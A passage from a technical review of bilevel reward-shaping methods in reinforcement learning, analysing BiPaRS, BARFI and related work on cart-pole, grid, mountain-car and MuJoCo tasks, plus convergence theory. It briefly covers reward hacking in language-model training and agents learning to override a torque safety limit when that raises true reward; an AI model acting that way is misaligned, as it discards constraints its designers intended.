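Hu and colleagues used cart-pole for most of their tests. In the discrete version the agent chooses between two pushes, and in the continuous version it also chooses the force. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves too far from the centre, or after 200 steps, so the highest score is 200. Each run lasted 1.2 million steps. Every 4,000 steps, they measured how long the agent kept the pole up, averaged over 20 episodes. They ran each test with 20 random seeds and started all shaping weights at 1.

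The cart-pole scores are approximate values from averaged learning curves. A referee complained that these curves had no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much the runs differed.

The good advice was a bonus of 0.1 for each push that straightens the pole. In the discrete version, the shaping methods came close to 200 with this bonus, while PPO on the true reward alone reached about 170. In the continuous version, PPO and the shaping methods differed little, and the average weight on the bonus rose from 1 to about 1.5 with meta-gradient learning and 1.8 with its incremental version.

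For the first misleading test, Hu and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty of 0.1 for reducing the pole's lean. The true reward for dropping the pole is -1. Under naive addition and without discounting, an agent that needs more than ten corrective pushes to survive an episode loses more reward by balancing the pole than by letting it fall at once.

Naive addition and dynamic potential-based advice scored poorly throughout training. In the continuous version, explicit mapping ended at about 130 and the two meta-gradient methods at about 180, close to PPO trained on the true reward alone. In the discrete version, the meta-gradient methods did better than PPO. The average weights turned negative, as expected, because the outer gradient keeps lowering the weight of a misleading reward after it passes zero.

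Hu and colleagues call a direct comparison with PPO meaningless here, because harmful rewards inevitably hurt training, and they plot PPO's score only as a reference. But it is the most useful comparison for a designer, who can always leave the shaping rewards out. Compared with PPO, the meta-gradient methods did well, losing little or nothing in the continuous version and gaining something in the discrete one.

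The gain came from inverting the advice. A referee of Hu and colleagues' paper noticed that the plotted weights fell as low as −100 and asked whether the scale was logarithmic. At a weight of −100, the penalty of 0.1 for every corrective push becomes a bonus of 10, ten times as large as the penalty for dropping the pole. The agent then learns almost entirely from the inverted advice. This works in cart-pole because the inverted advice describes a good policy, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle a reward whose opposite is also bad.

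The test also depended on the learning rate for the weights, which a designer would find hard to choose without knowing whether the advice was good. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 with the good advice and 0.0005, 50 times as high, with the harmful and random advice. They explain that they chose the higher rate to move the weights away from 1 quickly. With the lower rate, the average weights in the good-advice test had moved by only 0.5 and 0.8 by the end of training. If they had moved as far in the other direction, the harmful reward would have kept a weight of 0.5 or 0.2. Even at 0.2, the total penalty for 50 corrective pushes would equal the penalty for dropping the pole.

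In a second test, Hu and colleagues trained new policies with the weight functions learned from the harmful reward, keeping those weights fixed. These policies learned much faster than those in the first test and ended up performing better than PPO trained on the true reward alone. This addresses the concern that weights learned alongside a policy might suit only that policy. Hu and colleagues say the result proves that the weights are correct. It shows that they are useful, but any clearly negative weight would probably have been useful in this task. The faster learning also required an earlier full training run to obtain the weights.

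Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test of BARFI on a cart-pole task with a maximum score of 500. They tuned a proportional-derivative controller until it solved the task. This controller is a simple formula that sets the push on the cart from the pole's angle and how fast the angle changes. The good shaping reward gave the agent 5 when it chose the same action as the controller and −1 otherwise. The paper describes the misleading reward as favouring a poor policy, but the appendix defines it as the exact negative of the good one, so this is another test in which the shaping reward has the wrong sign everywhere.

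Their results for cart-pole and mountain car, unlike those of Hu and colleagues, come in a table of final scores:

| Task and shaping reward | BARFI | Naive addition | Potential-based baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, good advice | 487.2 ± 9.4 | 498.9 ± 1.0 | 8.98 ± 0.2 |
| Cart-pole, sign reversed | 475.5 ± 15.5 | 9.04 ± 0.2 | 500 ± 0.0 |
| Mountain car, good advice | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.99 ± 0.0 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |
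| Mountain car, bonus for speed | 0.90 ± 0.1 | 0.63 ± 0.1 | 0.00 ± 0.0 |

The agent trained with naive addition of the reversed advice learned to drop the pole after about nine steps. BARFI scored 475.5 with the same advice, only slightly below its score with good advice, even though its warm-up trains the policy on naive addition. When the advice was good, BARFI scored about 2 percent less than naive addition, a small loss given its protection against bad advice.

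BARFI also appears to have done this without a separate learning rate for bad advice, since the appendix lists one set of hyperparameters per task. But Gupta and colleagues chose those settings from a broad search, and their experiments took 15 to 16 years of processor time in total. They say that BARFI learns to disregard the misleading reward, but the cart-pole scores alone don't show whether it switches the reward off or inverts it.

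### One weight for all states

In these tests the shaping reward is either right in every state or wrong in every state, so a single weight for the whole task could be enough. The referee who objected to the word "harmful" predicted that a single learned weight might even beat the state-dependent ones, and asked Hu and colleagues to test this.

Hu and colleagues tested a single weight in continuous cart-pole, and the referee was right. With both the good and the harmful reward, the single-weight method learned better and faster than all the others, including the three state-dependent versions of BiPaRS. Hu and colleagues also report that the state-dependent weights differed only slightly between states and actions in these tests, so the network had in effect learned one number, but with more parameters to train.

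This is probably because every sample in a batch helps estimate the single weight, whereas a weight that varies by state has to be learned from fewer relevant samples. The wrong-sign results show that a bi-level method can learn whether advice is good or bad overall, but the simplest version of the method does this best, so the results aren't evidence for state-dependent weights.

### Wrong in some states

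The referee also suggested a test in which the shaping reward would be right in half the states and wrong in the other half. Hu and colleagues added one in continuous cart-pole, where the agent gets 0.1 for reducing the pole's lean when it leans right and −0.1 for reducing it when it leans left.

A single weight z can't correct both halves. It makes the reward for a corrective push 0.1z on the right and −0.1z on the left, so any value except zero encourages good pushes on one side and discourages them on the other. The best single weight is therefore zero, which removes the shaping reward entirely. A state-dependent weight can be positive on the right and negative on the left, so that it rewards corrective pushes on both sides.

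BiPaRS performed best in this test, and the single weight did worse than it had with uniformly good or bad advice. Hu and colleagues report this comparison only as learning curves, but it is the most direct evidence in the paper that weights need to vary by state.

Hu and colleagues also plotted a heat map of the weights that explicit mapping had learned for 100 states, which differ in cart position and pole angle but have both velocities fixed. The weight changes considerably with either position or angle, which they take as evidence that the method learned state-dependent weights.

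The map shows that the learned weights vary with the state, but it is less convincing as evidence that the method learned the right ones. Whether the advice is good depends only on which way the pole leans, so the ideal sign of the weight doesn't depend on the cart's position. Some variation with position could be harmless, since the size of the weight may not matter much, or it could mean that the network had only roughly found the boundary between good and bad advice. The map covers only explicit mapping, which was the weakest of the three methods in the continuous wrong-sign test.

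BARFI's grid tasks show more clearly where the weights change. In the first, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and gets a true reward of 100 for reaching the top right. The shaping reward adds 50 each time the agent enters the centre, which a designer might intend as encouragement on the way to the goal. If the two rewards are simply added, stepping in and out of the centre forever gives a discounted return of about 2,500 at γ = 0.99, far more than reaching the goal. Agents trained on this sum learned to loop around the centre and failed the task.

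The map shows that BARFI learned a negative weight at the centre, so the learned reward penalises the agent for going there, although Gupta and colleagues describe this as disregarding the bonus. In an open grid the penalty makes little difference, because the agent can go around the centre without taking a longer path. In a maze where every path to the goal led through the centre, it would discourage the agent from reaching the goal. The weights elsewhere on the map have no effect, because the shaping reward is zero there.

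A second grid task, in the appendix, resembles the half-wrong cart-pole test. Near the goal, the shaping reward is the negative of the number of steps to the goal, which encourages the agent to approach. Near the start, it has the opposite sign, so the agent earns more by staying away. For example, six steps from the goal, the misleading reward would be 6 per step. Collecting it forever would give a discounted return of 600 at γ = 0.99, six times the reward for finishing.

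Across 40 random seeds, BARFI learned weights that cancelled the misleading reward near the start, and Gupta and colleagues report that it still used the good advice near the goal. The shaping reward is nonzero in most of the grid, so this map shows more than the first one. Gupta and colleagues also plot the true reward plus the weighted shaping reward, which they call the effective reward. That plot leaves out φ₁, the reward that BARFI learns for each state, so it doesn't show the full reward used to train the policy.

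This is the best demonstration in either paper of a learner treating the same advice differently in different states, but it is a modest one, because the regions where the advice is good or bad are large and contiguous and the agent can easily visit all of them. The half-wrong cart-pole test is easy in a similar way, since a balancing pole leans both ways many times per episode.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies single weights in language-model training. The model trains on a weighted sum of a main reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, and the algorithm scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. In the experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward began to dominate, but not the final result of training.

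The accompanying analysis suggests why one weight may not be enough. Prompts, which correspond to states here, need different upper limits on the auxiliary weight. A single weight therefore can't exceed the lowest limit, which is zero if the data include certain kinds of prompt. These weights were fixed by hand, so the result doesn't test BiPaRS or BARFI, but it supports the case for letting weights vary with the state.

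### Random advice

In their third cart-pole test, Hu and colleagues used random shaping rewards between −1 and 1. A single reward could be up to ten times as large as the shaping rewards in the other cart-pole tests, and about as large as the true penalty for dropping the pole. Hu and colleagues warn that similar states and actions may have opposite rewards, which suggests that each state-action pair kept the same random reward at every visit.

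If so, the test is hard for a weight network, because such a network tends to give similar weights to similar inputs. To make every random reward useful, its weights would have to change sign between neighbouring states and actions as irregularly as the rewards do. Setting all the weights to zero is much simpler and would leave the agent with only the true reward.

Explicit mapping did best in the continuous version, with about 170 steps. In the discrete version, all three BiPaRS methods reached about 150 steps. They outperformed naive addition and dynamic potential-based advice, so the learned weights gave some protection against the misleading rewards.

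But PPO on the true reward alone had done better, reaching about 180 in the continuous version and 170 in the discrete one. The differences are small and come from curves without error bars, so they may partly reflect chance. Still, this is the only cart-pole test where inversion offers no easy gain, and the only one where the best version of BiPaRS fell below plain PPO in both settings. Hu and colleagues discuss only the scores for this test, not the weights, so it isn't clear how close the weights came to zero.

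The ranking of the methods also changed across experiments. Explicit mapping performed worst with the wrong-sign advice in continuous cart-pole and best with random advice. This makes it even harder to recommend one gradient estimator from these experiments.

### Rewards that compete with the task

A designer is more likely to supply a shaping reward that favours something reasonable, but conflicts with the task when the agent pursues it too far, than one that is random or has every sign wrong. Both papers test this kind of reward on simulated robots.

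Hu and colleagues used five robots from the physics simulator MuJoCo: Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The agent controls the torque at each joint, and the true reward is the standard one for each robot. The shaping reward is

f(s,a) = w · (0.25 − average absolute torque)

where w is a constant between 10 and 100, depending on the robot. The reward favours gentle movements. With HalfCheetah's w of 100, a robot that applies no torque gets 25 per step for doing nothing, while one that applies an average torque of 1 loses 75.

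The formula comes from earlier work on reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which trains a policy to respect limits such as a maximum average torque. Hu and colleagues compared BiPaRS with RCPO, naive addition and dynamic potential-based advice. They ran each method ten times, for 3.2 million steps per run (4.8 million with Walker2d), and plotted 95 percent confidence intervals.

The clearest result was on Hopper, where the two meta-gradient methods scored far above the others and explicit mapping also beat the baselines. The torque curves may explain this, since the meta-gradient agents first reduced their torque, as the shaping reward encouraged, and later increased it again. BiPaRS also raised the torque on Walker2d and slowed its decline on Swimmer and HalfCheetah. The methods therefore responded differently to the same shaping formula on different robots, as a designer would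 want. The weights were limited to between −1 and 1, so these results did not depend on weights as extreme as the −100 seen in cart-pole.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may fall short of the best published results because the shaping reward makes training harder. The shaping reward should have made little difference if the methods had quickly switched it off. Hu and colleagues don't discuss how PPO would have scored on the true reward alone, so the experiment shows that BiPaRS performs better than the alternatives with this shaping reward, but not how much the reward still lowers its score.

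Referees had other doubts about the torque test. RCPO limited torque for safety, and a referee of the paper by Hu and colleagues pointed out that learning to override the limit brings back the problem it was meant to fix. The comparison is also uneven, because RCPO tries to keep torque within the limit while BiPaRS is free to ignore it. An outer loop trained only on the true reward will learn to override a safety rule whenever following the rule lowers that reward, unless the true reward also includes the safety goal.

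Another referee wanted a test with roughly helpful advice, such as a bonus for Humanoid's speed or for keeping its head high. The referee thought the method was most promising for improving such advice, because a designer can remove a reward that is obviously bad.

In BARFI's HalfCheetah experiment, the rewards conflict in a similar way: the true reward is for moving forward, and the shaping reward is a penalty for applying torque. Gupta and colleagues tested the simulator's usual penalty and one four times as large. BARFI and the baselines all learned with the usual penalty, but only BARFI and its unrolled version made progress with the larger one, averaged over 15 trials.

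HalfCheetah's standard reward already includes a small torque penalty, which Hu and colleagues count as part of the true reward and Gupta and colleagues count as shaping. The BARFI experiment did not test weights that vary by state, because BARFI learned a single weight for the torque penalty. Reducing that weight from 1 to 0.25 would have restored the usual penalty, under which the baselines had learned without difficulty.

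The speed bonus in mountain car is closer to the roughly helpful advice that the referee wanted. The car has to build up speed by driving back and forth before it can climb the hill, so rewarding speed makes sense. But the bonus stops when the car reaches the top and the episode ends, so the agent may keep driving in the valley instead.

With this bonus, BARFI averaged 0.90 and naive addition averaged 0.63. Since each success is worth 1, these scores are roughly success rates. Both scores have a margin of 0.1, so the difference is less certain than the one in cart-pole.

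Gupta and colleagues list no baseline trained on the true reward alone, so the table doesn't show directly whether the speed bonus was misleading on balance. The potential-based baseline uses the speed bonus as a potential, which leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged because the bonus depends only on the state. That baseline scored 0.00, which suggests that the true reward alone would also have failed within the available training. If so, even naively adding the speed bonus was much better than omitting it, and BARFI improved on an imperfect but useful reward.

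### The potential-based baselines

In BARFI's cart-pole results, potential-based shaping strangely scored far higher with bad advice (a perfect 500) than with good advice (8.98). Gupta and colleagues present this as a pitfall of potential-based shaping for rewards that depend on actions, but most of the difference probably comes from how they built the baseline.

They treated the shaping reward itself as a potential over states and actions:

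F = γf(s′,a′) − f(s,a)

Adding up the discounted rewards from the current step onward cancels the intermediate terms, as with ordinary potentials, and leaves −f(s,a). An ordinary potential leaves the same remainder for every action in a state, but this one depends on the action and so can affect the choice between actions. The matching positive term arrives one step earlier, in a reward that the learner doesn't credit to this action.

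In cart-pole, the good advice gives f = 5 for the controller's action and −1 for the other one. The remainder is therefore −5 for the correct action and +1 for the wrong one, which puts the correct action 6 points behind. If the agent makes a wrong push and then a correct one, the first push earns a shaping reward of 0.99 · 5 + 1 = 5.95 at γ = 0.99. If both pushes are correct, the first earns 0.99 · 5 − 5 = −0.05. A single wrong push usually loses little true reward, because the next push can compensate for it, so the agent learns to push the wrong way. Reversing the sign of the advice puts the correct action 6 points ahead, which explains the perfect score.

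Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed a correction in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), which uses potentials over state-action pairs. The agent adds f(s,a) back to its value estimates when it chooses an action, which cancels the remainder. Gupta and colleagues write that there is no prescribed way to use potential-based shaping with action-dependent rewards. They don't describe this correction or cite the paper, though they cite another by Wiewiora from the same year. Their cart-pole result is therefore weak evidence of how a correct version would perform. The mountain car experiment with good advice has the same problem, because that advice also depends on the action.

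In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the potential-based baseline is dynamic potential-based advice, which can change the optimal policy. A referee recommended ordinary potentials or the method of Wiewiora and colleagues instead, and complained after the authors' reply that they hadn't addressed the problem. As a result, neither paper tests its method against the main established alternative, a correct form of potential-based shaping for advice about actions.

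These flaws don't affect the comparison with naive addition, where both methods have their most convincing results. But naive addition is easy to beat when the shaping reward is deliberately misleading. A harder comparison would include the true reward alone, a single learned weight and properly corrected potentials. Some of the BiPaRS cart-pole tests include the first two, but BARFI's main table includes none of the three.

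### Outside tests and later work

The methods' own developers ran all the tests of misleading advice described so far. Mguni and colleagues compared ROSA with BiPaRS in their cart-pole experiment, but they wanted to evaluate ROSA, and that one comparison can't replace a replication of the tests with misleading advice.

Surveys have mostly repeated the original claims. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) calls BiPaRS promising but says it needs further research on performance and broader applications. Bahrpeyma likewise relies on the two papers' own results and warns that the outer loop's signal can vary with the random seed. This warning is especially relevant to BiPaRS because its cart-pole curves do not show how much the runs differed.

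Anyone repeating the robot experiments would also have to choose a learning rate for the weights, because the appendix of Hu and colleagues is inconsistent. For the two meta-gradient methods, the text gives 0.001 and the table of settings gives 0.0005. Given how much they changed this rate between cart-pole tests, both values would be worth trying.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the two-level idea to training policies that also work in unfamiliar environments, which BiPaRS and BARFI don't test. It trains a policy on one set of environments and adjusts the shaping reward according to a separate validation score. This score could in principle also expose advice that helps only in the training environments, but the method isn't intended to correct a designer's mistakes.

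## When learned weights fail to switch shaping off

In most of the published tests with misleading advice, the learned weights corrected at least part of the damage, but the conditions were favourable. The agent received true reward often enough to learn from it, kept trying alternatives, and visited the states where the advice was wrong, and the true reward was the only standard of performance. Any of these conditions can fail. Hu and colleagues' robot experiments show what happens when the last one does. The other failures can be calculated from the update rules, at least in small examples, but how far they carry over to larger tasks is partly conjecture.

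### No true reward to learn from

If no episode in a batch earns true reward, the estimated outer gradient is zero. Suppose an agent succeeds in one episode out of 1,000 and the outer loop uses 20 episodes per update. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.999²⁰, or about 98 percent, so only about one update in 50 provides information about the weights. The agent needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. BARFI estimates the gradient of the true reward from three new episodes per round, so at the same success rate 99.7 percent of its rounds would contain no successful episode.

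The learned quantities can still move during this time. If a value network estimates Q, its early predictions are not exactly zero, and the weights drift with its errors until it learns to predict zero. BARFI also penalises the inner loop's discount factor γ̃, whether or not the agent earns any true reward. In a round without true reward, this penalty alone determines the update and lowers γ̃, which makes the agent more short-sighted and a distant goal harder to learn. Gupta and colleagues also list a regularisation strength for the reward function's parameters, although they set it to zero in cart-pole and mountain car. A penalty that pulls shaping weights toward zero could switch off misleading shaping without any true reward, but it would switch off helpful shaping just as readily.

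The outer loop gets less evidence about bad advice than about good advice. If good advice raises the success rate to 10 percent, 88 percent of 20-episode batches contain a success, and the outer loop can soon detect that the advice works. If bad advice leaves the rate at 0.1 percent, almost no batch contains one. Advice is therefore hardest to test in tasks where the agent rarely succeeds without help, and designers mostly add shaping to those tasks.

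This failure is a theoretical prediction, and the cart-pole tests of Hu and colleagues were unlikely to reveal it. Their true reward is −1 for dropping the pole, so an agent that always fails can still learn that later falls are better. At their discount factor of 0.999, a fall at step 10 gives a return of −0.99, while a fall at step 150 gives −0.86. A reward of 1 only for lasting all 200 steps would have been a harder test. BARFI's grid and mountain-car tasks do give reward only for success, and BARFI learned in both. Learning can therefore work with sparse rewards as long as the agent succeeds often enough, by chance or with the help of the shaping reward.

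### A policy that already follows the advice

Even where true reward is easy to earn, the outer loop depends on the policy still trying other actions. In the two-action task used earlier, action A earns a true reward of 1 and action B earns a misleading bonus with weight z. At z = 2 and a policy step size of 1, the one-step gradient is about −0.062 when θ = 0 and the policy picks both actions equally often. At θ = −5, the policy picks A with probability 0.0067 and the gradient is −0.000044, about 1,400 times smaller.

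The gradient shrinks this much because it contains the factor p(1−p) twice, where p is the probability of A. Similarly, the general formula of Hu and colleagues multiplies the gradient of log π after the policy update by the gradient of log π before it. At θ = −5, p(1−p) is about 1/38 of its value at θ = 0, which slows ordinary policy training by a factor of about 38 and the outer loop by roughly 38².

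The exact calculation overstates the problem in one respect, because an optimizer such as Adam enlarges small gradients. But it also leaves out sampling, which makes the problem worse. The policy picks A about once in 149 attempts, so 87 percent of batches of 20 attempts contain no A, and an optimizer cannot make up for the missing data.

Switching the shaping off also doesn't undo what the policy has learned from it. With the weight fixed at 2, about 160 policy updates take θ from 0 to −5. If the weight then dropped to zero at once, training on the true reward alone would take about 160 more updates to return the policy to even odds. A weight of −1, which inverts the bonus, would halve that number. When the policy has already gone wrong, inverting the bonus therefore corrects it faster than switching the bonus off.

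### Step sizes, starting weights and the scale of the advice

Whether the policy recovers depends on a race between the two loops. If the policy steps are small, the two-action task has an exact solution. Let β be the step size of the outer loop, z₀ the starting weight, and let the policy start at even odds. The weight and the policy then satisfy

(z − 1)² = (z₀ − 1)² − 2β(½ − p)

The policy starts to recover when the weight falls below 1, because B's bonus is then smaller than A's true reward. For a starting weight above 1, this happens only if

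β > (z₀ − 1)²

Otherwise p approaches zero first. With z₀ = 2 and β = 0.25, the weight stops at about 1.87 and the agent ends up picking B almost every time, even though both loops follow their exact gradients. With β = 4, the weight falls below 1 when p has dropped to 0.375. The policy then recovers, and the weight ends at about −1.24.

The policy's step size does not appear in this condition because it speeds up both loops equally. But making ten policy updates for each weight update has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a longer inner loop makes it easier for the policy to get stuck on B.

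The scale of the advice also matters. If the weight starts at 1, as in BiPaRS, and B's misleading bonus is F, the condition becomes β > (1 − 1/F)².

| Misleading bonus F | Outer step size needed for recovery |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | more than 0.008 |
| 2 | more than 0.25 |
| 10 | more than 0.81 |

A slightly excessive bonus is easy to correct, but correcting a bonus of 10 takes an outer step nearly 100 times as large. Hu and colleagues controlled the scale on the simulated robots by choosing a constant that made the shaping reward match the true reward early in training. A designer who doesn't yet know how much true reward the agent will earn can't easily do the same.

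Starting the weight at 0 would avoid the trap in the two-action task, because the agent would train on the true reward from the beginning. In a task with very sparse rewards, however, the agent would have neither shaping reward nor true reward to learn from, and the outer loop would have no gradient to increase the weight. The designer therefore has to choose the starting weight by guessing how good the shaping reward is, before there is any evidence.

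Hu and colleagues used a 50 times higher learning rate for harmful and random advice, which is consistent with this account. However, the sharp threshold comes from a task with one policy parameter and no sampling noise, and it is only a conjecture that large networks have a similar one. In the published cart-pole tests, policies that started with naive addition of the shaping reward did recover.

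### A reward that keeps changing

A large outer step helps the weight escape in time, but it also makes the reward that the policy trains on change quickly. BiPaRS uses PPO, which relies on a value network to predict future modified reward. In the cart-pole setup of Hu and colleagues, an episode lasts up to 200 steps. If every push earned the bonus of 0.1, raising the weight by 0.1 everywhere would change the value of the episode by about 1.8, whereas dropping the pole lowers it by at most 1. Until the value network adjusts to the new reward, it gives the policy poor estimates of how well its actions turned out.

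BARFI avoids part of this problem. Its inner loop uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adds up the rewards in each episode without a value network. BARFI also recomputes the rewards of stored episodes with the latest weights, but the policy still lags behind changes in the reward.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes shaping that varies from state to state from shaping whose parameters change during training. Learned weights vary in both ways. Variation between states does not cause instability by itself, because a fixed weight function z(s) defines another fixed reward. The instability comes from revising z while the policy trains on it. Bahrpeyma notes that established theory guarantees safety for fixed shaping signals, but how fast a signal can safely change remains an open question.

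A designer therefore has no general rule for choosing β. The policy may keep following a bad shaping reward if the step is too small, and may not learn anything well if it is too large. BARFI's ablations show that the step sizes matter a great deal, but they don't distinguish between these two explanations. Fast-changing weights plausibly destabilise training, but this is not an established cause of failure here.

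### States the agent seldom visits

The meta-gradient adjusts the weight function only through the states and actions in the sampled batch. If a table stored a separate weight for each state, an unvisited state would keep its starting weight of 1, and the full shaping reward would be added there, as in naive addition. Hu and colleagues instead used a small network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, which generalizes from common states to rare ones.

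The cart-pole experiment used advice that is right when the pole leans right and wrong when it leans left. If a policy kept the pole leaning right 99 percent of the time, the network would learn a positive weight for those states and might extend it to left-leaning states, where the advice needs a negative weight. The agent would then train on bad advice in the states where it had the least practice. The experiment didn't test this because the pole often leaned both ways.

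Misleading penalties are harder to detect than misleading bonuses. A bonus draws the agent to the states where the advice is wrong, so the outer loop gets plenty of data about them, whereas a penalty keeps the agent away. If the designer mistakenly penalises the only doorway to the goal, a policy that has learned to avoid the doorway rarely produces the episodes that would reveal the mistake. BARFI's misleading grid rewards did not test this case, because they drew the agent to the centre or kept it near the start, where every episode begins. The harmful cart-pole reward did not test it either, because although it was a penalty, the agent could not avoid the states where it applied.

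The formula implies that there is no direct evidence about unvisited states, but how badly a weight network generalises to them is an open empirical question. The published plots don't answer it, because Hu and colleagues averaged the weights over states the agent had experienced, and their heat map of 100 states doesn't include how often the agent visited each one.

### A true reward that leaves something out

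The outer loop can also work as intended and still remove advice that the designer wanted to keep. In the torque experiment, for example, BiPaRS made the robots use more torque on Hopper and Walker2d, although earlier work had used the torque limit as a safety constraint.

The referee of Hu and colleagues' paper who raised this problem also doubted that a higher reward was desirable when it came from violating the limit. A constrained policy may score lower on the true reward because it stays within the limit.

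Inverting the shaping reward could be worse than ignoring it, because the agent would receive a bonus for exceeding the torque limit. On HalfCheetah, the shaping reward is 100 times the result of subtracting the average torque from 0.25. An average torque of 0.6 therefore adds −35 per step at a weight of 1, but +35 at a weight of −1, the lowest that the experiment allowed. Hu and colleagues plotted the robots' torque but not their learned weights, so it is unclear whether the shaping reward was inverted.

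There is a good case for Hu and colleagues' reading of the experiment. They explain that they care only about the true reward and how their methods handle a conflict with it. Any shaping reward that conflicts with the task can test this, and excessive torque does no harm in a simulator. The method also needs some standard for judging shaping rewards. If a torque limit has to hold even when it lowers performance, it belongs in the true reward or in a separate constraint, because supplying it as shaping makes it optional.

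This defence justifies the experiment, but it is less reassuring for designers, who may use a shaping reward to express a concern that they forgot to include in the true reward or didn't know how to include. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned weights indicate the quality of the designed rewards and can help designers understand the problem. For a safety penalty, that interpretation would be wrong, because a low weight may only mean that acting safely reduces the true reward.

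Another referee compared learning the weights to an agent deciding how far to follow a human command, and recommended the paper *Should Robots Be Obedient?*. The comparison is apt, but an agent trained this way departs from the command whenever doing so raises the true reward. It cannot recognise when the command covers something the reward omits.

### What the convergence theorems cover

Theory might be able to rule out the failures that don't come from an incomplete true reward. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general two-level problem in which an inner loop trains a policy on a reward with adjustable parameters and an outer loop evaluates that policy by a separate measure. The outer loop's objective can also include a term that depends directly on the reward parameters. BiPaRS fits this form if the adjustable parameters are the weight function's and the separate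 measure is the true return. The measure can also be a model of human preferences between pairs of behaviours.

Standard theory for two-level problems assumes that the data used to judge the inner solution don't depend on that solution. In reinforcement learning the data do depend on it, because the policy determines which states the agent visits. Chakraborty and colleagues account for this dependence. Their algorithm makes a fixed number of policy updates before each reward update, and its outer gradient contains the inverse Hessian, as BARFI's does. They state a bound of order 1/T, where T is the number of episodes.

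The analysis by Chakraborty and colleagues requires each reward to have a single optimal setting of the policy parameters, so they restrict it to policies in table form or softmax form, in which action probabilities come from exponentiated scores. They write that with other policies, policy gradients can be expected to reach approximate local optima at most. Even a softmax policy may have no finite optimum without regularisation, as in the two-action task.

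Another approach is to use a penalty method, such as those in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024). A simple version subtracts from the outer objective λ times the gap between the best possible modified return and the policy's modified return, and improves the weights and the policy together. In the two-action task with z above 1, the gap is p(z−1), so the slope with respect to the weight is −λp. At θ = −5 and λ = 1, this is −0.0067, about 150 times the one-step gradient. A penalty may therefore preserve more of the signal when a policy follows bad advice, although this slope also vanishes as p approaches zero.

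Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, criticize penalty methods for needing many samples and Hessian-based methods for scaling poorly. Like Yang and colleagues, they avoid the Hessian by using the known form of the best policy under an entropy bonus. For a permitted error ε, their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε iterations and, up to logarithmic factors, 1/ε² samples.

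They also drop the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, an assumption about the outer objective that the previous best result needed. It requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed positive multiple of the objective's shortfall from its maximum, so the objective can be flat only at its maximum. Shaping weights can easily violate this. In the two-action task with an entropy temperature of 0.1 and z = 2, the true reward is almost 1 below its maximum, but the slope is only 0.00045. As z grows, the slope approaches zero while the shortfall stays near 1, so no fixed multiple works for all weights.

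Dropping the condition makes a theorem apply to more problems, but a small gradient then no longer implies a nearly optimal result. One such convergence result, from Zeng and colleagues, concerns points where the outer gradient is zero. At z = 2 in this example, the squared gradient is about two ten-millionths. An algorithm that stopped there would pass a strict numerical test of convergence, even though the weights hadn't switched off the misleading shaping and the agent picked the wrong action almost every time.

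The inner problem still needs strong assumptions too. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) reviews the field and concludes that most analyses require smoothness, convexity or other strong regularity of the inner objective. BiPaRS and BARFI meet such requirements only in part:

| Typical requirement | BiPaRS as implemented | BARFI as implemented |
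|---|---|---|
| One best policy per reward, changing smoothly with the weights | Neural-network policy with no listed regularisation | Penalty on policy parameters in the grid and cart-pole tasks, none in mountain car |
| Inner loop close to its solution before each weight update | One round of policy training | 15 updates, each on one stored episode |
| Outer gradient that reflects the inner solution | Approximation from the policy's input or its updates | Inverse Hessian approximated by six terms |

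Neither paper proves that its complete algorithm converges. BARFI's grid and cart-pole experiments come closest to the theory because their policies are linear in fixed features and their objective includes a penalty on the policy parameters. Even in these experiments, the expected return can have several local optima.

Following the theory more closely would mean training the policy longer before each weight update. With a one-step gradient, this longer training makes it easier for the policy to converge on behavior favored by a harmful shaping reward before the weight can adjust.

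## Weights per state compared with single weights, constraints and fading advice

A cruder way to guard against these failures is to learn one weight for each reward term, require the trained policy to perform at least as well as a reference policy, or let the advice fade. Some of these methods avoid the gradient problems of BiPaRS and BARFI, but they can't treat the same advice differently in different states. This limitation may matter little when the advice is good or bad in every state, since a single learned weight beat the state-dependent ones in those cart-pole tests.

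### One weight per reward term

Designers often supply several shaping rewards at once. Automatic successive reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues published in 2019, learns one weight for each of them:

r̃ = r + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, with w₁ + w₂ + … = 1

Hu and colleagues criticise this earlier method for assuming that every term helps, an assumption built into the sum constraint. Weight can move from a less useful term to a more useful one, but at least one weight must stay positive. If two terms both give a bonus of 2 to the same wrong action, every choice of weights still gives that action a bonus of 2.

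Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, use language models to choose weights for a team of agents that collects food on a grid. The shaping reward has the potential-based form

f = k · (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)), where Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s)

The six potentials φ cover behaviours such as approaching food, exploring the map and spreading the agents over several targets. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and k sets the overall strength.

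At two points during training, one language model uses the team's statistics to diagnose its problems, and another proposes new settings. The program then briefly trains copies of the current agents, one with each proposal and one with the old settings. It adopts a proposal only if the copy trained with it earns more true reward than the copy with the old settings and the gain looks stable.

LLM-ALSO has a bilevel structure because it judges the weights by the true reward of the policies trained with them. It searches for weights by trial, without a gradient. The weights don't vary by state, although the potentials do. If one potential is misleading, the program can set its weight to zero but can't invert the potential. If all six are misleading, only a smaller k can help.

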